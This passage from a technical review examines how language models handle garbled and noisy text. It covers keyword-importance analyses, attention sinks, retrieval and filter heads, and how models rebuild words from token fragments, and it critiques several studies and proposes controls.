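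The formula also doesn't measure the direction of the change. Deleting a token that was misleading the model can move the vector as far as deleting one that was useful. As written, the formula covers only the string, without the question. At the end of the GoldMine string, the model is predicting what follows `preventDefault`, which has little to do with stock prices, so a token could have a large effect on that prediction and none on the answer.

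The published analysis covers one model and one dataset. The model got half of the maths problems wrong when given these strings, but the analysis pools the strings from solved and failed problems. Comparing the two groups would show whether ranking keywords highly is linked to solving the problem.

Testing more models and datasets also wouldn't make the comparison between keywords and noise fair, because the keywords in a maths problem are mostly numbers, names and nouns, while much of the noise is brackets, exclamation marks and code. Deleting "7" probably disturbs a model more than deleting "!" in almost any text, whether or not the model has worked out which tokens belong together. A fairer test would compare deleting the keyword "starfish" with deleting "algebra" or "dinner", two noise words in the string for Carly's problem.

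A low rank doesn't mean that the model discarded the token. Some tokens have to come last in any ranking, and thirty tokens with small individual effects can have a large effect together. Adding or removing a lot of noise at once is a better test of whether it is harmless.

Duan and colleagues came close to doing this in a side experiment. They cut clean maths problems down to the tokens that seemed most influential, and in some versions scattered random tokens among them. With 70% of the tokens kept, four models averaged an accuracy of 0.20 without the random tokens and 0.21 with them. This may be better evidence for discarding noise than the importance ranking, since the random tokens did no measurable harm. But accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall. Shortening Carly's problem, for example, removed the number 14 and made it unsolvable. Because the cuts can remove necessary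 information, the low scores in this experiment (0.06 to 0.28) don't show that keywords alone are inadequate.

Inserted junk can sharply reduce a model's accuracy even when all the original text remains. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible control characters after every character of GSM8K problems. Without its step-by-step thinking mode, Qwen3-30B scored 94.1% on clean problems, 43.4% with one inserted character per original character, 4.7% with two and 2.6% with three. Splitting clean problems into single characters reduced its accuracy only to 91.4%, so the splitting accounts for little of the loss.

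If the model simply recognized junk and dropped it, two junk characters should do about as little harm as one. The model also seems to ignore junk much more easily when the junk is predictable. Accuracy was 67.1% when the inserted character was always the same, but 2.2% when Zhuo and colleagues drew it at random from a set of 256.

Larger models cope better. DeepSeek-Reasoner still scored 70.6% with three inserted characters. But models do some of the cleaning in their written answers, rather than while reading the prompt. With one inserted character, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up problem, correct or not, in 67.3% of its responses. Adding one example of such a rewrite to the prompt raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

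The evidence that keywords matter is stronger than the evidence that noise doesn't, though the search method makes it harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues started the search from the original words, so the final strings were almost certain to contain many of them. They also tried starting without these words and barring the algorithm from adding them, and report much worse results. The obvious explanation is that the strings work largely because of their keywords, but the worse starting point may also have made the search harder and caused it to miss usable strings.

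### The puzzle of the shuffled baseline

The result on shuffled text, which was meant as a baseline, is the hardest to explain with the keyword account. The shuffled text contains every word of the original, and its only junk is exclamation marks. The searched strings are missing some of the original words and contain far more junk. If models kept the keywords and discarded everything else, they should do at least as well on the shuffled text as on the searched strings.

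Models scored much lower on the shuffled strings than on the searched ones. The five models not used in the search averaged 0.54 on shuffled SynContextQA and 0.80 on the searched version. On SimGSM8K, they averaged 0.27 on the shuffled version and 0.54 on the searched one. All seven models scored higher on the searched strings on both datasets, which keyword selection alone can't explain.

NUS Computing treats the gap as confirmation that the searched strings contain structured patterns. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the same article's claim that models ignore the gibberish. The search could improve on the shuffled text only by moving or repeating keywords or by adding other tokens. If the other tokens had no effect, the whole improvement must come from moving or repeating the keywords.

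#### Perhaps the search improved the word order

If this reply is right, most of the account still holds. Models would still discard noise, but some of the keywords would have to be in a helpful order. In the GoldMine string, "The", "stock" and "price" appear in their original order, with junk in between.

Wang and Wei (2026) found in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* that word order within short runs can matter a lot. They gave models a written chain of reasoning and asked for the final answer. In one set-up, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy (83.5%). Shuffling all the words reduced it to 69.6%, but shuffling them in blocks of three, with the order inside each block intact, reduced it only to 78.3%.

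Wang and Wei also patched internal states from the three-word version into the fully shuffled one. Patching layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference between the two versions, and patching later layers recovered much less. The second and third words of each block contributed more than the first. That makes sense for a decoder, because only the first word of a block has lost its usual neighbour on the left.

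Models needed much longer intact runs of text when the question was shuffled than when the reasoning was. Duan and colleagues' contexts are probably more like the questions, because they are short and state each fact once. So the shuffled baseline may be weak simply because shuffling destroys the connections between words.

The string for Carly's problem is a counterexample, though. In it, "14" comes just before "starfish" and the nearest animal after "7" is "seastar", which reverses the pairing in the problem. A model that relied on nearby words would swap the two animals' numbers, so the search didn't improve the local order of the numbers in this string.

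#### Perhaps some of the junk has meaning

A noise token may still mean much the same as a word in the clean text. The searched string for the EcoGardens sentence contains "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", which resembles a German word for packaging material. In the GoldMine string, "GM" could be an abbreviation of the company's name. Duan and colleagues would have counted all of these tokens as noise. The search favours any token that helps the two models reconstruct the sentence, so it is likely to find foreign synonyms and abbreviations.

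Recent models can use text of this kind. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable, using symbols, emoji and words from several languages. University students answered questions about the results less accurately than questions about the original texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. GPT-5.4 and two other models kept about 96–98% of their usual accuracy on questions about long passages when GPT-5.4 wrote the compressed text, but only about 74–79% when Kimi wrote it.

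These models wrote their text as a compression of the original, whereas Duan and colleagues found their strings through a token-by-token search. The experiment still shows that much of a text's meaning can survive in tokens that the original never contained. If this also happens in strings found by search, models are using some of the tokens assumed to be noise.

#### Perhaps meaningless junk helps in other ways

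Tokens that add no information can also affect an answer. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that meaningless tokens improved a model's performance on maths problems when placed between the system prompt (the general instructions) and the question. They didn't help in the other positions tested, and at the very end of the prompt they reduced accuracy to zero because the model just repeated them.

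The search may have found junk that makes a model more likely to treat the string as something to decode. The strings for GoldMine, Carly and EcoGardens all contain "OK", and the last also contains "Parse". Three examples are weak evidence, but such tokens would help the search even if they were unrelated to the sentence. If so, adding this kind of junk to another string of keywords should also help.

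#### Perhaps the shuffled text is a poor test

A model may score low on shuffled text because the text lacks the necessary information or because the format is unfamiliar. O'Connor and Andreas designed their experiments to separate these explanations. In models trained on text with words missing, keeping only the content words made predictions only slightly worse. Predictions suffered much more when they removed the same words only at test time, from the input to a model trained on ordinary text. If the unfamiliar format is the problem, the search helps by turning the keywords into a form that models handle better, without necessarily adding information.

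Presentation makes some difference. Duan and colleagues repeated their tests as a two-turn conversation, giving the model the context first and the question after a short acknowledgement. The average score for shuffled text in the five outside models rose from 0.54 to 0.60 on SynContextQA and from 0.27 to 0.33 on SimGSM8K. Llama-3-8B improved most, from 0.29 to 0.51 on SynContextQA. The searched strings still scored higher, averaging 0.86 and 0.51. Their lead over shuffled text stayed at 0.26 on SynContextQA and shrank from 0.27 to 0.18 on SimGSM8K, so an awkward format accounts for only part of it.

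Newer models sometimes handle shuffled words well. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled every word of the reasoning that models had written for competition maths problems, then made the models answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 89.7% with the shuffled reasoning and 88.7% with the original, while OLMo-3.1-32B scored 77.7% and 78.0%. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.3% with the original to 62.2% with the shuffled version. All three scored below 4% when the words were replaced with random draws from the same reasoning, so the models weren't solving the problems from scratch.

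This task is much easier than Duan and colleagues' maths problems because the reasoning usually contains the finished answer, and the model only has to find it. When the answer was a computer program, which depends heavily on order, OLMo's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 0.25%. This difference probably also explains why Duan and colleagues' shuffled baseline did twice as well on SynContextQA, where the answer is in the text, as on SimGSM8K, where the model has to work out what each number refers to.

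Most of these replies could be true at once, and the published baselines can't distinguish between them. A fairly easy experiment that would help is to keep every keyword of a searched string in place and replace the noise tokens with random ones. If accuracy stayed near 0.80 and 0.54, the arrangement of the keywords would explain the advantage over shuffled text, and the claim that models discard noise would look much stronger. If accuracy fell towards 0.54 and 0.27, the models must have been using the noise tokens.

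## The case that attention heads do the selecting

The keyword account doesn't explain how a network would separate keywords from noise. Attention heads are the obvious candidates for doing this, because only they move information between positions. If they do the selecting, the irrelevant tokens stay in the text but add little to the answer.

### How a head can ignore some tokens and pool others

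Suppose one relevant token has a score that is higher by $\Delta$ than the score of each of $n$ noise tokens. Its attention weight is then

$$a=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}.$$

If the relevant token's score leads by 4, the token gets a weight of 0.52 among 50 noise tokens but only 0.10 among 500. With a lead of 8, the weights are 0.98 and 0.86. Because the lead is in the exponent, increasing it by only about 2.3 offsets ten times as much noise. But the scores have a limited range, so attention must eventually spread out as texts get longer, according to a proof cited in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

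The same formula lets a head combine tokens. If two relevant tokens each score 8 higher than 50 noise tokens, each gets a weight of about 0.50, and the head outputs roughly the average of their value vectors, no matter how much junk lies between them. But the two scores have to be close for the head to combine them evenly. If one token scores 8 higher than the noise and the other 6 higher, the weights are 0.87 and 0.12, and the head mostly copies the first. Averaging also loses the word order unless the value vectors contain information about it.

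Noise tokens can get a lot of attention weight and still do little harm, because their value vectors can mostly cancel out. In the first example, the 50 noise tokens share a weight of 0.48, or just under 0.01 each. If their value vectors all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.07, compared with 0.52 for the relevant token. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 0.48.

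So the amount of junk matters less than the attention scores it receives and what it contributes. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' finding that inserting the same number of control characters did far more damage when the characters varied than when one character was repeated.

### Heads with nothing to read

A head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. This is called an attention sink, a name that comes from research on models that keep only a sliding window of recent text in memory. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out of the window, and keeping four of them fixed the problem.

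Sinks are very common. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 78% in the 405B version, give the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.8.

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it uses the first token as a sink. The first token's value vector is very short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

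A sink could protect a model from junk in the same way. Suppose the first token's attention score is 8 higher than that of each of 50 noise tokens. The noise then gets only about 0.02 of the weight in total, and if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. A relevant token has to score higher than the sink as well as the noise to get most of the weight. If its score is 12 above the noise, it gets 0.98 of the weight, but if its score is only 4 above, it gets 0.02. This threshold could be a problem for garbled text, because a damaged keyword may match the query slightly less well and leave the head outputting almost nothing.

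Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A variant of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

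Experiments on full-sized language models support this explanation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without a gate that can reduce each head's output depending on the current internal state. The gate cut the share of sinks from 46.0% to 6.4% without making the model worse at predicting text. Heads without a gate therefore seem to use sinks to reduce their output.

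Sun and colleagues also explain how heads distinguish the first token. Early layers give it enormous values in a few dimensions. The usual rescaling step then makes everything else in its vector negligible, so its key is nearly the same whatever the token is. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of vocabulary entries developed these extreme values when placed first, so a prompt that begins with junk should still have a working sink.

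In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found changes in the internal states two to three layers before sinks are visible in the attention weights. Editing those states weakened the later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

Researchers disagree about what models gain from sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from mixing too much in long texts, and they found more sinks in small models trained on longer texts. Sun and colleagues think sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. In their experiments, increasing the maximum length had little effect, but sinks became much rarer when training excluded predictions made from short contexts.

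If Barbero and colleagues are right, sinks may also limit the damage from a garbled word. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the network when they removed the beginning-of-text marker. But removing the marker can also damage a model in other ways, which may partly explain the wider spread. In the small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The Gemma test also replaced one ordinary word with another, so it didn't involve garbled text.

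*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. They look alike in the attention weights, but one kind has very short value vectors and adds almost nothing, while the other has value vectors of normal length and sends the same information to many positions. If language models have both kinds, a high weight on the first token doesn't prove that a head is inactive.

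### Selecting heads in readable text

Evidence that attention heads do the selecting must include heads that find the relevant token when there is one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for such heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model a question that the sentence answers. One hidden sentence was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, who were told to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

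They credited a head with copying a token when the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence and the head's highest weight was on that same token in the prompt. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copied:

$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied}}{\text{tokens in the hidden sentence}}.$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. About 3–6% of heads qualified in models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. Switching off the top 50 or so lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50%, while switching off random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads cut the score by as much as 23.1%, while switching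 off random heads made no significant difference.

When only some of the retrieval heads were switched off, a model might include the sandwich in its answer but leave out the park, so different heads seem to copy different parts of the answer. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as one would expect if no other token had scored higher than this attention sink.

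*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same score to find retrieval heads. The score is poorly suited to garbled text because it counts only exact copies. If a head reads the fragment "ace" in "Frnace" and helps the model write "France", its score doesn't increase, even though this is the ability in question.

Selecting an item by its meaning is closer to what garbled text requires. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items followed by a question, such as which one is a fruit. They suspected that certain heads encode the category in their query and compare it with each item's key.

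To test whether the queries encode the requested category, researchers took the queries at the end of a prompt that asked for a fruit and patched them into a prompt with a different list and a question about vehicles. If the queries do encode the category, the model should name the fruit in the second list. Patching one head at a time often had too little effect, partly because other heads compensated, so the researchers used 1,024 examples to train a mask that selected a small group of heads. With 79 heads patched, the model chose the item in the second list that matched the first prompt's category in 86.3% of test cases.

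The same heads also worked for choosing people by profession (83.6%) and, less reliably, by nationality (50.4%). Adding the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" made the model look for either one, with a success rate of 65%.

In another experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the query for "fruit", then swapped the fruit's key with an unrelated item's key. The model then chose the unrelated item 78.3% of the time. So the query specifies the category, the keys describe the items, and the model chooses the item whose key best matches the query.

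The researchers then switched off the filter heads by letting the last token read only the first token through them, which is much like forcing the heads into an attention sink. They used questions the model had answered correctly, so its accuracy before the change was 100%.

| Task | Heads switched off | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
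| Choose it from lettered options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Filter heads are essential for picking out an item, but not for every task that involves selection. The model can evidently count matches, or detect that one exists, largely without these heads.

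The model also selects differently when the question comes before the list. In that case, patching the queries had almost no effect, because the model had already marked the matching item when it read the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the mark on a different item, the model chose that item instead. Cao and colleagues put their golf question before the scrambled report, so GPT-4 could have marked useful words as it read. Duan and colleagues put their questions after the searched strings, so the model has to rely more on filter heads.

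### Whether the effect depends on the tokens a head reads

Switching off a head shows that it affects the output, and its attention weights show which tokens it attends to, but neither shows that the effect comes from those tokens. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) directly tested whether it does in Qwen3-14B. The model read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 in the prompt. It wrote each code one character at a time, so each choice was a single token.

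A small group of heads again had a large effect. When the model wrote a code's first letter, which indicates a broad area of medicine, eight of its 1,600 heads accounted for 62% of the margin by which it preferred that letter to the alternatives. Copying those eight heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of the original choice. Random groups of eight heads had almost no effect in either test.

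Saha Roy then prevented individual heads from attending to the tokens they seemed to rely on, without changing the rest of the network. Head 11 in layer 30 helps when the model has to distinguish a code from a similar one that it mentioned earlier. The head puts about a third of its attention on the earlier mention, and blocking that attention removed the head's entire effect in the median case. Blocking the same number of tokens in mentions of other codes removed none of the effect.

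Two other heads read the lines of the list that contain codes with the chosen first letter. Blocking those lines removed 70% of the effect of head 21 in layer 28, but only 33% of the effect of head 36 in layer 26. Both heads gave the lines nearly half of their attention, so we couldn't have seen this difference from attention weights alone.

This is good evidence that some heads work by reading particular tokens, but the blocking may have done more than remove information. For head 11 in layer 30, blocking the earlier mention reduced the margin by 0.44 on average, while replacing the head's output with its average reduced it by only 0.27. Blocking a token also gives the remaining tokens more weight, so the head may have copied something from them that counts against the right choice. The control doesn't rule this out, because the head normally gives the control tokens little attention and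 blocking them frees up little weight.

It is also unclear what information the head uses from the earlier code. Replacing the code with filler text lowered the margin about as much as replacing it with an unrelated code. Most of the drop came through other parts of the network.

A head that reads the right tokens doesn't necessarily support the right answer. The heads that pushed hardest against the model's choice of first letter read the relevant lines almost as selectively as the heads that supported it. Even a head that selected perfectly could therefore lower the answer's score.

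### What happens to unexpected words

In *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers* (2023), Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri tested how attention changes when a word doesn't fit. They replaced one token in each of about 20,000 English sentences with an unlikely one, then measured the attention from that token's position to itself. They did this in five models of the BERT type, which read a whole sentence at once and fill in missing words.

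In the last layer of RoBERTa base, this self-attention fell from 0.124 to 0.043, and the other four models showed similar drops in at least one later layer. Ruscio and colleagues concluded that the models handle odd words by discarding their information and relying on the context. That would be a useful first step in repairing a damaged word.

The layer-by-layer results are less consistent. In RoBERTa base, self-attention rose in four of the five layers before the last and stayed the same in the other. In BERT, it fell in the last three layers but rose in the five before them. So the effect is strongest near the output and doesn't hold throughout the higher layers.

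Ruscio and colleagues also report that the freed attention spread evenly over the rest of the sentence. Their evidence is weak, because their test only found no significant difference between the two attention patterns. They also averaged all the heads in each layer, so a few heads could have focused on a helpful word without changing the average much.

The experiment also doesn't show whether *other* positions ignore the odd word, as filtering would require. And BERT-type models have practice with odd words, because they are trained to restore words that have been replaced with random ones. They can also use the words on both sides, whereas a decoder can use only the preceding words. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on decoder-only models, so it is at best an early sign of how chatbots treat garbled words.

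### Would the same heads work on garbled text?

Wu and colleagues, Sen Sharma and colleagues, and Saha Roy all identified their heads using readable text. The long, unrelated text around a hidden sentence consists of ordinary words, and the right and wrong items in a list are equally well spelled. Other researchers have found heads that respond to typos and heads that let distractors in, but it is still an inference that retrieval or filter heads do the selecting when the text is garbled.

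The inference is fairly strong for junk inserted between intact words, because the keywords enter the network undamaged and a filter head only has to score them higher than the junk. Filter heads still worked well with seven wrong items in the list, but a typical searched string contains far more junk tokens than that. Wrong items are also probably easier to tell apart than fragments of code that don't resemble anything in particular.

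The inference is weaker for damaged words. Filter heads failed almost completely at picking out rhyming words (4.1%), so they seem to select by meaning rather than by sound or spelling. The key at "ace" in "Frnace" will match a query for a country only if earlier layers have already combined the fragments into a representation of "France". Selection therefore can't replace the rebuilding of damaged words, and may depend on it.

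A direct test could reuse the filter-head experiment with a clean question and a garbled list. One version would insert junk between intact items, another would add typos to them, and a third would scramble their letters. Researchers would switch off the 79 heads found in clean text, using only questions that the model answers correctly with those heads on. If the same heads also do the selecting in garbled text, accuracy should collapse in all three versions, while switching off random heads should have little effect.

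Researchers could then use patching to find the cause of the failures. If the model overlooks "bnaana" when asked for a fruit, they could replace the key at the word's last fragment with the key of "banana" from a clean run. If the filter heads then attend to the word, the problem was the damaged word's key, not the query.

Researchers could also block the filter heads from attending to the junk. If accuracy stayed the same, either the heads already gave it little attention or their attention to it didn't affect accuracy. If accuracy rose, the heads had been passing on some of the junk.

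## The case that models rebuild words from their pieces

A model could come to treat "Frnace" as the name of a country by rebuilding the word from its fragments. In this account, early layers combine a word's fragments into a single vector, usually at the last fragment, and later layers use that vector much as they would use the vector of an intact word.

Models have to rebuild words from pieces even when the text is clean. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces has anything to do with north or east. Researchers call joining such pieces detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work from 2022. If models learn to do this for rare words, they may also be able to do it for damaged ones.

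### Whole words inside the model

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2-7B rebuilds split words. They split single-token words at random into two to five pieces ("cats" became "ca" and "ts") and fed the pieces to the model after 100 tokens of ordinary context. At every layer, they checked which input embedding best matched the vector at the last piece. The best match was the original word's embedding more than 80% of the time in layer 15, and for 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

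Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last fragment and put it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between vectors, because the model could use the rebuilt word in another prompt. But the model never wrote 22.6% of the words correctly, whichever layer the vector came from.

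The researchers also tested whether the model needs the rebuilt word. In only about 5% of layers, the MLP output at the last fragment decodes to the whole word. When they removed just those outputs for words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", the share of words that the model rebuilt fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little or no difference.

They then asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It answered 88% correctly. Removing random MLP outputs reduced its accuracy to 74%, and removing the outputs that decoded to the country's name reduced it to 41%. Removing any MLP outputs may damage the model's memory for facts, so the effect of removing the country's name is better measured from 74% than from 88%.

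A newer experiment suggests that larger models also preserve a word's identity. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) split 500 common words in two and derived one vector from each pair of fragments. In five models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B, this vector matched the right word among the 500 in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Simpler methods, such as averaging the two fragments, reached at most 66.8%.

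Later parts of the network seem to work with whole words. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), some heads copy text token by token, while others copy words by meaning. The second kind matters for translation and inexact copying. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B single vectors for words that normally take several tokens, without changing the rest of the model. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text fell from 52.2% to 51.9%.

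### What happens to the fragments

If one vector represents the whole word, the separate pieces may become harder to find. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the token at a given position, and the tokens just before it, from the vector at that position. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a long word or a name such as "Star Wars", even for that token itself, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model turns several tokens into one unit.

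They used the effect to search for such units. A string of tokens scored highly if the probes became worse at identifying the tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, but not the tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the search found about 1,800 strings for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it missed most of the multi-token words in the articles, and for Llama-3-8B only 5% of the strings were words or names. Some of the others were phrases, such as "gold medalists". So erasure doesn't reliably show which words a model has rebuilt, and the study covered only these two Llama models.

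"Erasure" is also too strong a word, because the information about the fragments remains, though it becomes hard for a linear probe to read. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different inputs lead to different internal states, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from those states. A misspelling must therefore also remain recoverable after the model has worked out the intended word.

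### Familiar text, unfamiliar splits

One way to test whether models rebuild words from their pieces is to change where the tokens begin and end without changing any letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, splitting the text either at random or into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. All three did well given how different these splits are from the ones in their training text.

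Those three were chat models. Plain pretrained models answered character-split questions in gibberish, such as "I aam glade tio hear", though it was sometimes on topic. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words, it got 90.8% right, close to the chat version's 92.0%. Models evidently need chat training to answer such questions sensibly, but not to recognize the words.

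Both versions also confused odd splits with spelling mistakes. Given a correctly spelled word in an unusual split and a real misspelling in its standard tokenization, they picked the misspelling 48.2% and 55.8% of the time (guessing would give 50%). So the model can identify the word even when its internal state differs from the one the intact word produces. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model continues in the style of what looks like badly misspelled text, whereas a chat model has learned to reply fluently whatever the user's text looks like.

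Results in English may overstate how well models handle unusual tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 24% of its score on average, Qwen3-8B 11% and Gemma-3-12B 10%. Splitting text into single characters lowered all three models' scores more than random splits did. Most of the loss remained when the unusual split had about as many tokens as the standard one, so longer input can't be the main cause.

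Models coped worse in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces, even though they get more practice at joining fragments in those languages. They may learn particular combinations of fragments rather than a general skill. But these languages also tend to have less training text, and Ghosh and Jyothi didn't separate these two explanations.

### Measuring word recovery

None of these robustness tests shows that a model rebuilds words in order to answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to show this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They split questions into single characters, then measured the rebuilding and disrupted it.

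At every character position in a layer, they found the five vocabulary tokens whose input embeddings best matched the residual stream. The recovery score is the share of the question's standard tokens that turn up anywhere among these guesses:

$$R^{(\ell)}=\frac{|T\cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|},$$

where $T$ is the set of distinct tokens in the standard tokenization and $P^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all the guesses in layer $\ell$.

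For example, "The capital of France is" has five standard tokens. If the guesses in layer 6 include "The", "of", "France" and "is" but not "capital", that layer scores 4/5, or 80%.

The table gives each model's highest score in any layer on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, along with its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, standard tokenization | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
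|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, while Llama recovers only about a quarter there and most of the rest much later. Each model shows roughly the same pattern on all four question sets, and when the text is split at random instead of into characters.

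The score can overstate how many words the model recovers. The example sentence has 24 characters including spaces, so there are up to 120 guesses for five words, and a common word such as "of" could easily appear by chance. A word also counts when it appears in the wrong place. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so some "recovered" words could be predictions of what comes next.

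Yang and colleagues checked for this by counting a word only if it appeared at one of its own characters. If "is" had appeared only at the letters of "France", the example's score would fall from 80% to 60%. In the real data, the scores fell only slightly and the pattern across layers stayed the same. Allowing from one to twenty guesses per position didn't change the pattern either, so the score seems to measure something real.

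### Removing the recovered word

For the first causal test, Yang and colleagues tried to delete the recovered word from the model's internal state. In the example, they would take the residual stream at each letter of "France" and measure how far it points in the direction that stands for "France" in the final matrix. They would then subtract that part:

$$h_j\leftarrow h_j-\langle h_j,w_t\rangle\,w_t .$$

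Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at character $j$, and $w_t$ is the direction for the word. They repeated the subtraction in every layer from a chosen layer to the last, because a later layer could otherwise add that direction back.

When the subtraction started in an early layer, accuracy dropped substantially in all three models. The drop shrank as the starting layer moved later, until it almost disappeared. In Llama, removing the quarter of words that it recovers early lowered accuracy a lot, but starting the subtraction after the later wave of recovery had little effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the recovered words early on and doesn't need them afterward.

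Starting the removal earlier also interferes with more layers, so the test can't show that the early layers matter on their own. It does show that removing the words only in late layers is nearly harmless.

More seriously, the paper reports no control that subtracts the wrong word, such as "Spain" from the letters of "France". Word vectors often share a large part, so subtracting any of them may remove some of it. Kaplan and colleagues' ablation is more convincing in this respect because it compared the loss with that from random removals. In addition, the formula removes exactly the intended part only if $w_t$ has a length of 1.

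Yang and colleagues detected words with the input embeddings but removed them using the final matrix. These matrices are separate in Qwen2.5-7B, so the test may have removed a different direction from the one the score measures.

### Blocking attention within a word

For the second test, Yang and colleagues used attention masking to stop the characters of a word from exchanging information:

$$A_{jk}\leftarrow-\infty\quad\text{for all } j,k \text{ in the word.}$$

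The letters of "France" can then still attend to "capital" but not to one another. Again, blocking from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy a lot, and blocking only from a later layer reduced it much less. Blocking in just the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores in all three models. This links the rebuilding of words to the model's answers, since blocking attention between the letters disrupts both.

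In one example, the researchers split a question about the capital of France into letters and blocked attention only within "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17, "Berlin" at 0.12 and "Madrid" at 0.07. The model evidently still represented the question as asking for a city, and probably a capital, but had largely lost the information about which country. This is what we would expect if blocking attention within a word disrupts the rebuilding of that word and leaves the rest of the question intact.

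"Paris" was still the most likely answer, perhaps because the model could read the individual letters of "France" from later positions and join them there. The test may therefore understate how much the model depends on joining the letters.

The test may also overstate this. Yang and colleagues describe it as blocking attention to *other* characters in the word, but the formula includes the case $j = k$, so a character can't attend to itself either. The character stays in the residual stream, but the heads can no longer process it at its own position, and their attention shifts to other tokens. Blocking only each character's attention to itself would show how much of the damage comes from this. Blocking the same number of characters in a neighbouring word would be another useful control.

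### Which heads join the pieces

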